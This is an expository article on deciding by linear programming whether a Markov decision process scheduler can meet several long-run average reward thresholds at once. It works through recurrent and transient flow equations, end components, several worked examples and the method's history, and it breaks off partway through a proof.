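# Deciding by linear programming whether a scheduler can meet several long-run reward thresholds in a Markov decision process

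## The question: several long-run averages, one scheduler

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a controller acting in a partly random environment. At each step the system is in some state, the controller picks an action, and the system moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model comes from 1950s operations research. Engineers use it for inventories, communication networks and robots, and it is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act by receiving rewards.

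In the classical theory, each step earns one reward, and the goal is to find a scheduler that maximizes the average reward. Often, though, several quantities matter, each with a minimum that its long-run average must reach. The question is whether one scheduler can meet all the minimums together. It can exactly when a certain linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities, has a solution.

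For example, Benini, Bogliolo and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Power Management*, describe a simplified laptop disk drive that draws 2 watts while it runs and nothing while it is off. It switches off almost instantly, but switching back on takes 2 seconds at 4 watts, or 8 joules. If the controller switches the drive off as soon as it is idle, a one-minute gap between requests uses 8 joules instead of 120, but a three-second gap uses 8 joules instead of 6. Either way, the next request waits 2 seconds. The controller has no advance information about how long a gap will last.

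Benini and colleagues model such a system as an MDP. Each state consists of the condition of the drive, the queue of waiting requests and the condition of the source of the requests. The actions are commands to change the drive's condition. A designer might want to know whether any rule for switching the drive keeps average power to at most 1 watt and the average queue to at most half a request.

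### Runs and schedulers

An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set of actions for each state, a probability P(t|s,a) of moving to state t after action a in state s, and an initial distribution μ over the states. A run is an infinite sequence s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, ... of states and actions that the model can produce. A reward function r assigns a number r(s,a), possibly negative, to each action in each state.

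A scheduler is a rule that picks the next action. It may use the whole history so far and may pick at random. (The term is "policy" in reinforcement learning and "strategy" in much of the computer science literature.) Once the scheduler is fixed, every event along a run has a definite probability, so we can speak of expected values.

Schedulers differ in how much they remember and whether they randomise. For the drive, "switch off whenever the queue is empty" is memoryless and deterministic because it depends only on the current state and always chooses the same action there. "Switch off with probability 0.3 whenever the queue is empty" is still memoryless, but randomised. "Switch off once the queue has been empty for five steps in a row" needs memory, because the state holds no record of the last five steps. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil,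 Brožek and colleagues, 2014), the main source for the general theory, describes memory as a set of notes, with one rule for updating the note and another for choosing an action based on the note and the state. About five notes are enough for the last example, but some schedulers need infinitely many, for instance to count steps without end.

### The long-run average

The average reward over the first T steps of a run is the sum of r(s_1,a_1) to r(s_T,a_T), divided by T. The limit of this average as T grows, which would be a natural definition of the long-run average, may not exist. For example, suppose a machine has a single state and two actions, on and off, with a reward of 1 for each step on. The scheduler keeps it on for 1 step, off for 2, on for 4, off for 8, and so on, doubling the length each time. The average is exactly 1/3 at the end of each off-block and approaches 2/3 at the ends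 of successive on-blocks, so it has no limit.

The limit inferior (lim inf) is the lower edge of that swing, 1/3. The average eventually stays above any number smaller than 1/3. The limit superior (lim sup) is the upper edge, 2/3. If the average converges, the two are equal.

A threshold is supposed to guarantee a minimum, which is one reason to use the lower limit of the average. Another is that with several rewards, the upper limits can all be high even when the rewards compete. If the same machine also earns a second reward of 1 for each step it is off, the two rewards never total more than 1 per step, yet the upper limits of their averages are both 2/3. If each block is a hundred times as long as everything before it, both upper limits rise to about 0.99, as if the machine could be both on and off nearly all the time. Lower limits avoid this problem because the two can never add up to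 more than 1.

The long-run average can also depend on the order in which one takes the limit and the expectation. Brázdil and colleagues take the lower limit along each run and then the expectation over runs. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) takes the expected average at each time T first and then the limit, with costs and upper limits in place of rewards and lower ones. Suppose the scheduler tosses a fair coin at the start and follows either the doubling pattern above or its mirror image, with on and off exchanged. The expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the second method gives 1/2. But every run has a lower limit of 1/3, so the first method gives 1/3. The first method never gives a larger value than the second, so it is the stricter test. The two methods agree for schedulers with finite memory because,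 as Brázdil and colleagues point out, the ordinary limit then exists with probability 1.

Costs can be treated as negative rewards. If c is the power drawn and the budget is 1 watt, the reward is r = −c and the threshold is −1. The lower limit of the average of −c is minus the upper limit of the average of c, so the requirement is that the expected upper limit of the average power is at most 1 watt. This is again the cautious reading, because if the average oscillates, the upper end of the oscillation counts against the budget.

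### The decision problem

The input is an MDP with initial distribution μ, reward functions r_1, ..., r_k and thresholds v_1, ..., v_k, all in rational numbers so that an algorithm can read them exactly. The question is whether there is a scheduler σ such that, for every i from 1 to k,

E_σ [ lim inf_{T→∞} (1/T) · ( r_i(s_1,a_1) + ... + r_i(s_T,a_T) ) ] ≥ v_i.

The threshold vector v = (v_1, ..., v_k) is achievable if a single scheduler σ meets all k thresholds in expectation. The thresholds apply only to the expected long-run averages, so individual runs may fall short. Requiring every run to meet the thresholds is a different problem, with different answers.

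With a single reward, one could in principle check every memoryless deterministic scheduler, because one of them is always optimal. There are finitely many of these, at most |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, as Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*. The count grows fast, to about 3.5 billion for 20 states and 3 actions.

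With several rewards, checking only the finite list of memoryless deterministic schedulers can give the wrong answer. The on-off machine has two such schedulers. "Always on" is best for the first reward and earns averages of (1, 0), while "always off" is best for the second and earns (0, 1). Neither meets the thresholds (0.4, 0.4), but a scheduler that tosses a fair coin at each step earns (0.5, 0.5) and meets both. This is normal when goals conflict; Luo and Pappas observe that typically no single policy is best for every objective.

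So the list has to include randomised schedulers, and there are infinitely many of them. Trying a grid of probabilities does not help much. Among memoryless schedulers, the thresholds (1/3, 2/3) require the machine to be on with probability exactly 1/3, which a search in steps of one tenth misses. Schedulers with memory make the space larger still. A search might find a scheduler that works, but a billion failed attempts would not show that none exists.

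### Where a run can settle

The rewards a run earns in its first million steps do not affect its long-run average, which depends only on where the run ends up. End components describe where that can be. An end component is a non-empty set of states together with a set of actions that never lead out of those states and that let every state in the set reach every other. A scheduler can stay inside an end component forever. Conversely, whatever the scheduler does, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

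Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the definition with a four-state example. One state has an action that loops back to it, and the state and this action form an end component. Another state also has a loop, plus a second action that moves to a neighbour with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays. The neighbour's only action leads straight back. These two states give three end components: the state with its loop, the pair with the two actions that link them, and the pair with all three actions. Only the last is maximal, meaning that no larger end component contains it. The start state belongs to no end component, since a run leaves it and never returns. The example therefore has four end components, two of them maximal.

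Researchers classify MDPs by how many such places there are and whether a scheduler can move between them. Under a fixed memoryless scheduler, a state is recurrent if a run that visits it is certain to return, and transient otherwise. The recurrent states are divided into recurrent classes, which are closed groups of states that can all reach one another.

An MDP is unichain if every memoryless deterministic scheduler has just one recurrent class. For example, if a delivery robot's battery forces it back to the same charging dock whatever route it takes, every scheduler keeps returning to the dock, so none can have two recurrent classes. When transitions are deterministic, an MDP is unichain exactly when any two cycles share a state. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) cites this as a sign of how stringent the unichain condition is.

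In a model with two rooms and a door that opens from both sides, a robot can stay in its room or go through. The scheduler "always stay" has two recurrent classes, one per room, so the model is not unichain. But the robot can always change rooms, so the model is weakly communicating. An MDP has this property if it has one closed set of states that can all reach each other, plus possibly states that are transient under every memoryless scheduler, such as an entrance hall that the robot leaves at the first step and cannot re-enter.

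In the third case, the door locks behind the robot, so it can stay in the first room forever or go through once and never return. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the example of a steep slope that a machine can descend but not climb. They write that mistakes can always be undone in a weakly communicating model, which this one is not. The general case, with no restrictions, is called multichain. It includes all weakly communicating models, which in turn include all unichain models. Usage varies, however. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) reserves "multichain" for models in which some memoryless scheduler has two or more recurrent classes. By that definition, the rooms with the ordinary door are multichain too.

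A weakly communicating MDP has exactly one maximal end component, while any other MDP has at least two. When there are several, the scheduler's early choices and chance together determine which one the run stays in.

Much of the earlier work on several rewards assumed the unichain case, where the mathematics is easier, but this assumption is hard to check. Tsitsiklis (2007) proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that deciding whether it fails is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm is known. The proof turns a logical formula into an MDP with two special states, which a scheduler can keep in separate recurrent classes only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. By contrast, a standard graph search can test whether an MDP is weakly communicating. The decision problem above assumes neither property, so a method that solves it for all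 finite MDPs doesn't need to test for them.

### Linear programs

A linear program consists of finitely many unknowns, a list of linear equations and inequalities they must satisfy, and usually a linear quantity to maximise. It is feasible if some choice of values satisfies the whole list. Answering a yes-or-no question only requires checking feasibility, so there is nothing to maximise.

A small example is a server with one state that finishes 10 jobs a second and draws 2 watts while on, and does neither while off. Let x be the long-run fraction of time it is on, between 0 and 1. A threshold of 6 jobs a second means 10x ≥ 6, and a budget of 1 watt means −2x ≥ −1. The first requires x to be at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.5, so the program is infeasible and no scheduler meets both. With a budget of 1.3 watts, any x from 0.6 to 0.65 works. There are infinitely many schedulers, but the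 program needs only one unknown because the averages depend only on x. With more states, the fractions can't be chosen freely, since a drive cannot alternate between running and being off without spending time starting up. The unknowns of the general program are therefore the long-run frequencies of actions and a flow that leads to them.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The older simplex method is fast on most practical problems but can take exponentially long on contrived ones. For MDPs with known, rational data, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the input's length as the number of digits needed to write down all the probabilities and rewards. Brázdil and colleagues build their linear program in polynomial time,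 so the whole decision problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of rewards, with no assumption about the chain structure.

A running time polynomial in the length of the input can still be large, because the input lists every state and the number of states multiplies when systems are combined. A drive with 5 conditions, a queue of 0 to 10 requests and 3 levels of demand has 165 states. Ten such drives under one controller have about 10^22 states.

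## The linear program: long-run frequencies and the flow that leads to them

Long-run averages depend only on how often the scheduler takes each action, so we start with those frequencies. They are enough in unichain models, but a three-state example will show that they are not enough in general.

### Long-run frequencies must balance

Let x(s,a) be the expected long-run fraction of steps in which the scheduler takes action a in state s. Together these numbers are the recurrent flow. If the fractions converge, the expected long-run average of reward r_i is the sum of r_i(s,a) · x(s,a) over all states and actions. Each threshold then becomes a linear inequality:

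Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) · x(s,a) ≥ v_i.

(For some schedulers the fractions never converge. They make the proof harder but leave the program unchanged.)

The fractions are not free. A run cannot enter a state twice without leaving it in between, if a loop counts as leaving and entering again. So over the first T steps, the number of entries into a state and the number of exits from it differ by at most one. After division by T the difference vanishes as T grows, which gives one balance equation for every state s:

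Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · x(s',a') = Σ_a x(s,a).

The right-hand side is the fraction of steps that the run spends in s. Each term on the left is the fraction of steps in which the scheduler takes a' in s', times the probability that taking a' in s' leads to s. The balance equations still hold if we multiply every x(s,a) by the same number, so we also require that the x(s,a) add up to 1.

A simplified version of the disk drive shows how much these equations determine. Each step lasts 2 seconds. While the drive is on, the controller can keep it on or switch it off. While it is off, a request arrives with probability 0.1 per step and forces it to start up. Starting up takes one step, after which the drive is on.

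All four frequencies can be written in terms of c, the fraction of steps in which the controller switches the drive off. Balance at the off state requires c + 0.9 · x(off) = x(off), so the drive is off for a fraction 10c of the time. Balance at the start-up state means that the drive is starting up for a fraction 0.1 · 10c = c of the time. The controller keeps the drive on in the remaining fraction of steps, 1 − 12c.

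If the power draw is 2 watts while on, 4 while starting up and 0 while off, the average is 2 − 18c watts. To keep the average within 1 watt, c must be at least 1/18, or about 0.056. If start-ups can take up at most 6% of the steps, c can be anything from 0.056 to 0.06. If the limit is 5%, the program is infeasible.

### Why balance is enough in unichain models

The cut-down drive is unichain because it has a single recurrent class under any policy. That class is the on state alone if the controller never switches the drive off, and all three states otherwise. For unichain models, the linear program consists only of the balance equations, the constraint that the long-run frequencies sum to 1, and the reward thresholds.

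To see why, take any solution x. In each state s where x is positive for some action, let a memoryless scheduler choose each action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the total for s. In the other states it can do anything. The balance equations ensure that the state totals form a stationary distribution: if the state at one step has this distribution, so does the state at the next. When there is only one recurrent class, this is the only stationary distribution, and the long-run state frequencies equal it wherever the run starts. So the scheduler produces exactly the frequencies x. The program does not include the initial distribution μ because μ does not affect these frequencies. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) credits the result to Cyrus Derman, whose 1970 book on Markov decision processes has a chapter on such constraints.

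In any model, unichain or not, the balance equations force x to be zero outside the end components. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) proves this by tracing where flow goes. An action is "used" in a state if x is positive for that pair. If a used action can lead to a state t, then flow enters t, so by balance flow also leaves t, and some action is used in t. Used actions therefore never lead out of the set of states where some action is used.

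It remains to show that if used actions lead from s to t, they also lead back from t to s. Suppose they do not, and let T be the set of states that have used actions but cannot reach s through them. Flow enters T from the other states and none returns, so the other states together would lose more flow than they receive, which contradicts balance. The used actions and their states are therefore a union of end components.

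### Where balance alone fails

Suppose a robot has one decision to make at the start and another from then on. It earns two rewards, output and safety.

| State | Action | Next state | Output | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | go | site (0.8) or base (0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| start | hold | base | 0 | 0 |
| site | fast | site | 1 | 0 |
| site | careful | site | 0.5 | 1 |
| base | idle | base | 0 | 1 |

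The robot can never leave site or base, so the model is multichain. Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for output and 0.7 for safety.

No action leads to start, so balance requires x = 0 for both actions at start. At site and base every action is a loop, which adds the same amount to both sides of the balance equation, so balance holds there for any values of x. The only other condition is that the fractions for fast, careful and idle sum to 1. The values 0.3, 0.7 and 0 satisfy it and give an output of 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 and a safety of 0.7, which meet both thresholds.

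But in this solution the robot is at site all the time, and no scheduler gets it there with probability above 0.8. No scheduler can carry out any other solution either, so (0.6, 0.7) is not achievable. A short certificate proves this.

The balance equations determine only whether some scheduler could meet the thresholds from some initial distribution. For any x that satisfies the equations and sums to 1, one could draw the first state with the probabilities that x gives to the states, and a memoryless scheduler would then keep the frequencies at x. A robot that starts at site can earn (0.65, 0.7), but the robot in this example starts in a different state.

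The balance equations can also allow too little flow in a state. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, describes a model with three equally likely starting states, one of which the run can never leave. On average over runs, every scheduler spends at least a third of its long-run time in that state. But the balance equations, even with the requirement that the frequencies sum to 1, also have solutions that give it no time.

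### Adding the transient flow

The program still lacks the starting point and the route. To add them, split each run into two phases. In the first the scheduler moves around, and at some moment it settles and from then on acts so as to produce the long-run frequencies. Let y(s,a) be the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s before it settles. These numbers are the transient flow, and for every state s they must satisfy

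μ(s) + Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · y(s',a') = Σ_a y(s,a) + Σ_a x(s,a).

The left-hand side is the expected number of arrivals in s during the first phase. Starting in s counts as an arrival and has probability μ(s). The sum is the expected number of later arrivals, because each time the scheduler takes a' in s', the run moves to s with probability P(s|s',a').

The right-hand side accounts for what happens after each arrival in s. The scheduler either takes another first-phase action, which adds to some y(s,a), or settles in s. It settles only once per run, so the expected number of times it settles in s equals the probability that it settles there. The equation sets this probability equal to Σ_a x(s,a).

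Unlike x, y is a count and can be larger than 1. If an action succeeds one time in twenty and otherwise changes nothing, a scheduler that repeats it until it succeeds takes it 20 times on average.

The last term may look wrong. Σ_a x(s,a) is already the long-run fraction of time in s, and a run has no obvious reason to settle in s with exactly that probability. The scheduler can arrange it, though. Suppose a run starts in state A, and the only action in A leads to B and the only action in B leads back to A. In the long run it spends half its time in each, so x is 1/2 for both. The transient equations are then

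1 + y(B) = y(A) + 1/2 at A, and y(A) = y(B) + 1/2 at B.

One solution, y(A) = 1/2 and y(B) = 0, describes a scheduler that tosses a coin at the start. On heads it settles in A at once, and on tails it takes one more step and settles in B. The run is the same either way, and only the step that counts as the start of the second phase changes.

The same works in any end component. A scheduler inside one can reach any of its states with probability 1, so it can pick a state at random, with the probabilities x requires, and go there before settling. The extra steps count towards y.

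The complete program is to find non-negative numbers x(s,a) and y(s,a) that satisfy

- for every state s, the balance equation: Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · x(s',a') = Σ_a x(s,a);
- for every state s, the transient equation: μ(s) + Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · y(s',a') = Σ_a y(s,a) + Σ_a x(s,a);
- for every i from 1 to k, the threshold: Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) · x(s,a) ≥ v_i.

A threshold vector v is achievable exactly when this program has a solution.

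The program no longer includes the condition that x sums to 1 because the transient equations imply it. When we sum these equations over all states, the μ(s) add up to 1. The second term on the left becomes the total of all the y, because the probabilities P(s|s',a') sum to 1 over s for each pair (s',a'). The same total appears on the right, so it cancels, leaving 1 = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a).

The program has two variables for each state-action pair, 2|S| equations and k inequalities. If the drive with 165 states has three commands in every state, its program has 990 variables, 330 equations and 2 inequalities, one for power and one for the queue. Each additional reward adds one inequality. Most coefficients are zero if each action can lead to only a few states. The unichain program is about half the size, since it needs neither y nor the transient equations.

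The same constraints can also be used to maximise one expected average reward subject to thresholds on the others, a problem known as a constrained MDP. The objective is then the sum of r(s,a) · x(s,a), where r is the reward being maximised.

### The example, solved

Now take the robot with thresholds (0.6, 0.6). Balance still gives x = 0 for both actions at start. Loops at site and base cancel from the transient equations, just as they do from the balance equations. What remains is

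- at start: 1 = y(go) + y(hold);
- at site: 0.8 · y(go) = x(fast) + x(careful);
- at base: 0.2 · y(go) + y(hold) = x(idle);
- for output: x(fast) + 0.5 · x(careful) ≥ 0.6;
- for safety: x(careful) + x(idle) ≥ 0.6.

Write g for y(go) and c for x(careful). The equation at site gives x(fast) = 0.8g − c, and x(idle) is 1 − 0.8g because the total is 1. The output threshold becomes 0.8g − 0.5c ≥ 0.6, and the safety threshold becomes c ≥ 0.8g − 0.4. If c is as small as safety permits, the output is 0.4g + 0.2, which reaches 0.6 only if g is at least 1. By the equation at start, g is also at most 1. So y(go) = 1 and y(hold) = 0. Safety then requires c ≥ 0.4 and output requires c ≤ 0.4, which leaves

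x(fast) = 0.4, x(careful) = 0.4, x(idle) = 0.2.

Output and safety are both exactly 0.6, and no other x works. The robot always goes, and four times in five it arrives at site, where it can be fast in half of the steps and careful in the other half. The earlier values for (0.6, 0.7) fail because they put a flow of 1 at site, where the equation allows at most 0.8.

With this behaviour, no single run meets both thresholds. A run at site averages (0.75, 0.5), which is too little safety, and a run at base averages (0, 1), which is no output. Only the average over runs is (0.6, 0.6).

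### How much freedom the transient flow has

In this example x is unique, but y is not. Loops cancel in the transient equations, so y(site, fast) could be 0 or 1,000. The larger value describes a scheduler that chooses fast for a long time before it settles, which doesn't change the long-run frequencies. The transient equations still hold if we add to y any flow that satisfies the balance equations. Some solutions therefore have positive y in an end component that the run never reaches, where the flow just circulates. In those solutions y no longer counts anything that happens, but this doesn't affect the thresholds, which involve only x.

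Different routes can also lead to the same frequencies. In an example of Kallenberg's, a run starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. From state 1 it can go to 2 or 3. It can never leave 2, and from 3 it can stay or move to 2. The task is to spend as much time as possible in state 2, but no more than half. Kallenberg's solution sends all the runs that start in 1 to state 3 and moves a flow of 5/16 from 3 to 2, which gives 3/16 + 5/16 = 1/2 in state 2. Sending the runs that start in 1 directly to 2 and moving only 1/16 from 3 to 2 gives the same share, since 3/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/2. But no route can bring the share of state 2 below 3/16, because the runs that start there stay. If the upper limit on state 2 were 1/8, some frequencies within the limit would satisfy the balance equations, but none would satisfy the transient ones.

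Communicating models, in which every state can reach every other under some scheduler, are a class of multichain models in the broad sense of the word. The transient equations never rule anything out in these models. Kallenberg cites a theorem, proved by Filar and Schultz in 1988, that a model is communicating exactly when, for any numbers b(s) that add up to zero, some non-negative y has outflow minus inflow equal to b(s) in every state. The transient equations require this difference to be μ(s) − Σ_a x(s,a). Those numbers add up to zero whenever x adds up to 1, so a suitable y always exists in a communicating model.

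The balance equations, the total of 1 and the thresholds are therefore enough to decide the question for communicating models. They are also enough for weakly communicating models, because the extra states all eventually lead into a single maximal end component. This smaller program works for the two-room robot with the ordinary door, but the robot whose door locks behind it needs the full program.

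Even then, y is useful for finding a route to the states where the run should stay. Kallenberg gives a communicating example with three states in a row and a single reward. The run can stay in any of them, for 2, 3 and 4 per step respectively, or move to a neighbour. The best solution of the smaller program is to stay in state 3 all the time, which correctly gives the optimal average of 4. But x is zero in states 1 and 2, so it doesn't determine which actions to take there, and a scheduler that picks them arbitrarily might stay in state 1 forever, earning 2 per step. If the run starts in each state with probability 1/3, a y that solves the transient equations sends 1/3 from state 1 to state 2 and 2/3 from state 2 to state 3.

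### Coupling by state or by end component

Brázdil and colleagues connect the two flows differently. Their program has an additional variable for each state, here called w(s), for the probability that the scheduler settles in s. In the transient equations w(s) takes the place of Σ_a x(s,a). For every maximal end component C, a further equation then requires

Σ_{s in C} w(s) = Σ_{(s,a) in C} x(s,a).

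So the probability of settling somewhere in C must equal the fraction of long-run time spent in C, but the two may be distributed differently over the states inside C. In the example with A and B, the run can settle where it starts, with w(A) = 1, w(B) = 0 and no transient flow.

Matching the flows state by state allows exactly the same thresholds, even though it looks stricter. Setting w(s) = Σ_a x(s,a) turns a solution of the state-by-state program into a solution of the other program.

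The converse can be proved one maximal end component at a time. Within a component, the differences between w(s) and Σ_a x(s,a) sum to zero, and every state can reach every other. By Filar and Schultz's theorem, some additional transient flow inside the component therefore moves the surplus from the states where w is too large to those where it is too small. Adding this flow to y gives a solution of the state-by-state program. In the robot example there is no surplus to move, since site and base each form a single-state maximal end component.

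The choice is mostly a matter of convenience. The version with w needs |S| more variables and requires finding the maximal end components first, which a graph search can do in polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues note that one could eliminate w and use x directly, but they keep w because it makes the proofs easier. They also point out that the equation requiring the scheduler to settle with probability 1 is redundant, for the same reason that the total of 1 is redundant above. Brázdil and colleagues assume a single initial state, but replacing it with a distribution μ changes only the constants in the transient equations.

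Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, return to the state-by-state form, but allow some of the flow in every state to leave for an imaginary state where every reward takes its lowest possible value. This cannot make an unachievable vector look achievable, since no run of the model earns less. It lets them search for a small part of the model that is enough to meet the thresholds, because they can assign the lowest rewards to any flow into the rest.

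### Where the program came from

According to Kallenberg, d'Epenoux introduced linear programs for MDPs in 1960 for discounted rewards, which count less the later they arrive. De Ghellinck and Manne treated average rewards the same year, using the balance equations alone. They assumed that all states form a single recurrent class under every memoryless deterministic scheduler, which is a stronger condition than unichain.

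Denardo and Fox gave the first analysis of the general case in 1968. They proposed a pair of linear programs, one of which has both flows, x and y, for a single reward. Finding an optimal scheduler from a solution was still laborious, and in Derman's 1970 treatment it could take two linear programs and a combinatorial search. Derman remarked that nobody had published a "satisfactory treatment" of the program with two flows when there are several recurrent classes. Kallenberg was looking for a thesis subject in 1976, and he and his supervisor, Arie Hordijk, started from that remark. In *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains* (1979), they showed that solving one linear program is enough to find an optimal scheduler.

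With several thresholds, using the simplex method requires an explicit list of equations and inequalities for the frequencies that schedulers can produce. In 1972 Derman and Veinott still had no such list for the general case. Kallenberg's 1983 monograph supplies one. A vector x is a possible limit of the expected frequencies exactly when some y, together with x, satisfies the transient equations. Kallenberg adds that he had recently learned that Veinott already knew this in 1973. Hordijk and Kallenberg published the method for constrained problems in 1984, in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*.

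The constrained version also changed the role of μ. With a single reward, some scheduler is optimal from every starting state, so any positive weights can replace μ. With several thresholds, there is generally no such scheduler, so μ must be the true initial distribution, with zeros for states where the process cannot start.

Kallenberg's statement of the equivalence in the 2012 article needs a small correction, because it defines each average cost by a lower limit and requires that limit to stay below a bound. The on-off machine gives a counterexample when one cost is 1 for each step on, another is 1 for each step off, and both bounds are 0.1. The two frequencies add up to 1, so the program is infeasible. Yet a scheduler that alternates between on and off blocks, each a hundred times as long as everything before it, brings both lower limits down to about 0.01. The equivalence holds if the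 average costs are defined by upper limits instead. The 1983 monograph avoids the problem because it places the constraints on the limiting frequencies.

The standard reference on constrained MDPs is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Brázdil and colleagues approached the general problem from computer science. Their transient equations go back to a 2008 paper in which Etessami and colleagues studied schedulers that must reach several sets of target states with given probabilities.

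Brázdil and colleagues' result is also stronger because their scheduler needs only two memory states. The 1984 method produces a scheduler whose rule can change at every step, and finding it involves listing all memoryless deterministic schedulers, which Kallenberg calls prohibitive. Because Brázdil and colleagues' scheduler has finite memory, its long-run average reward is the same whether one takes the limit or the expectation first. The same threshold vectors are therefore achievable under both definitions of the long-run average.

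The program is still in use, though the names of its variables vary. Baier and colleagues call x and y the recurrent and transient flows. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) uses the same two sets of variables to maximise an average reward, and calls x a steady probability and y a "deviation value". The second name fits how Kallenberg computes y for a given memoryless scheduler. He starts from the deviation matrix, which measures how much the expected number of visits to each state differs from the number given by the long-run frequencies alone. Some of these differences are negative, so he adds a multiple of the steady flow in each recurrent class. The transient equations still hold because that flow balances.

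## From a solution to a scheduler

Every solution of the linear program translates directly into a scheduler that meets the thresholds. Besides the current state, the scheduler has to remember only whether it has settled.

Let x(s) be the sum of x(s,a) over the actions a in state s, and let y(s) be the sum of y(s,a) over the same actions. The scheduler has two modes and starts in the first.

- In the first mode, each time the run arrives in a state s, the scheduler switches to the second mode with probability x(s)/(x(s) + y(s)). If it does not switch, it takes action a with probability y(s,a)/y(s).
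- In the second mode, it takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/x(s), and it never switches back.

Starting in s counts as an arrival. If the scheduler switches in s, it already chooses its next action there by the second rule.

For the robot with thresholds (0.6, 0.6), if y is zero at site and base, the switching probability is 0 at start and 1 at the other two states. The robot therefore switches as soon as it reaches either of those states, and at site it chooses between fast and careful with equal probability at every step. If y(site, fast) is 1,000 instead, the switching probability at site is 0.8/1,000.8, or 1 in 1,251, and a robot that reaches site takes fast 1,250 times on average before it switches.

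### A one-way example

The robot does not need the memory if y is zero at site and base, because the switching probability is then 0 or 1 in every state and the state alone determines the mode. *MultiGain* (2015), a tool for these problems, searches for such memoryless schedulers. It has to decide for each state whether the run can settle there, which turns the linear program into a mixed integer program, which is generally much harder to solve.

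Brázdil and colleagues give a two-state example in which a scheduler needs memory to meet the thresholds (0.5, 0.5). The run starts in state 1, where the scheduler can stay and earn 1 of the first reward, or move to state 2, from which it cannot return. In state 2 it can only stay, earning 1 of the second reward at each step.

Balance at state 1 forces x(move) = 0. The loops cancel from the transient equations, which leaves

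1 = y(move) + x(stay in 1) at state 1, and y(move) = x(stay in 2) at state 2.

The thresholds require both recurrent flows to be at least 1/2. Since they add up to 1, both are exactly 1/2, and so is y(move). If the loops carry no transient flow, the switching probability is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 in state 1 and (1/2)/(1/2) = 1 in state 2. The scheduler therefore tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads it stays in state 1 forever and earns (1, 0), and on tails it moves to state 2 and earns (0, 1), so the expected averages are (0.5, 0.5).

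A memoryless scheduler cannot do this, because it moves to state 2 with the same probability p at every step in state 1. If p = 0, it earns (1, 0). If p is positive, the run reaches state 2 with probability 1 and earns (0, 1). With p = 0.001 the run spends about 1,000 steps in state 1, but those steps don't affect the long-run average.

Deterministic schedulers fail even with unlimited memory. The model has no randomness, so a deterministic scheduler produces a single run, which either moves at some step or never does. The result is again (1, 0) or (0, 1). Neither kind of scheduler can get close to (0.5, 0.5), since neither can meet even the thresholds (0.4, 0.4).

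The example refuted a 2007 claim by Krishnendu Chatterjee, one of its authors, that memoryless randomised schedulers can get arbitrarily close to every achievable vector. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) had already used a similar model for a different kind of goal. Its scheduler must visit each of two states infinitely often with positive probability, but a run that moves to the second state cannot return to the first. The scheduler tosses a coin on its first visit to the first state and, if it is still there afterwards, never tosses again.

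### Why the scheduler meets the thresholds

The rules never divide by zero. The transient equation makes x(s) + y(s) equal to μ(s) plus the transient flow into s. A run starts only where μ is positive, and the first mode takes only actions with positive y, so x(s) + y(s) is positive in every state where the run arrives in the first mode. The second mode takes only actions with positive x, and the balance equations ensure that these actions lead only to states where x is positive.

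The rest of the proof shows that the scheduler switches with probability 1, that it does so in each state s with probability x(s), and that it then produces the frequencies x(s,a).

**No recurrent flow is out of reach.** Let U be the set of states that the first mode cannot reach. No run starts in U. No transient flow enters U from outside either, because the scheduler takes every action that carries transient flow in a reachable state with positive probability, so the states it leads to are reachable too. Summing the transient equations over U therefore gives

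(transient flow from U to U) = Σ_{s in U} y(s) + Σ_{s in U} x(s).

The left-hand side is at most the first sum on the right, which is all the transient flow out of states in U, wherever it goes. So the second sum must be zero, and no transient flow leaves U. For example, a robot that always holds never reaches site. The loop flow y(site, fast) can still be 1,000, but then the equation at site is 1,000 = 1,000 + x(site), so x(site) is zero.

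**Switching is certain.** In the first mode, the run moves among finitely many states with fixed probabilities. It can avoid switching forever only if it enters a set C of states that the first mode never leaves and where it never switches. In such a set x(s) is zero everywhere, so the sum of the transient equations over C is

Σ_{s in C} μ(s) + (transient flow into C from outside) + (transient flow from C to C) = Σ_{s in C} y(s).

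All transient flow out of states in C stays in C, so the third term on the left equals the right-hand side. The first two terms must then be zero. No run starts in C, and no action of the first mode leads into it, so the run never enters C.

**The scheduler switches in s with probability x(s).** Let N(s) be the expected number of arrivals in s during the first mode. On each arrival, the scheduler remains in the first mode and takes action a with probability

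y(s)/(x(s) + y(s)) · y(s,a)/y(s) = y(s,a)/(x(s) + y(s)).

For the reachable states, the expected arrivals therefore satisfy

N(s) = μ(s) + Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') · N(s') · y(s',a')/(x(s') + y(s')),

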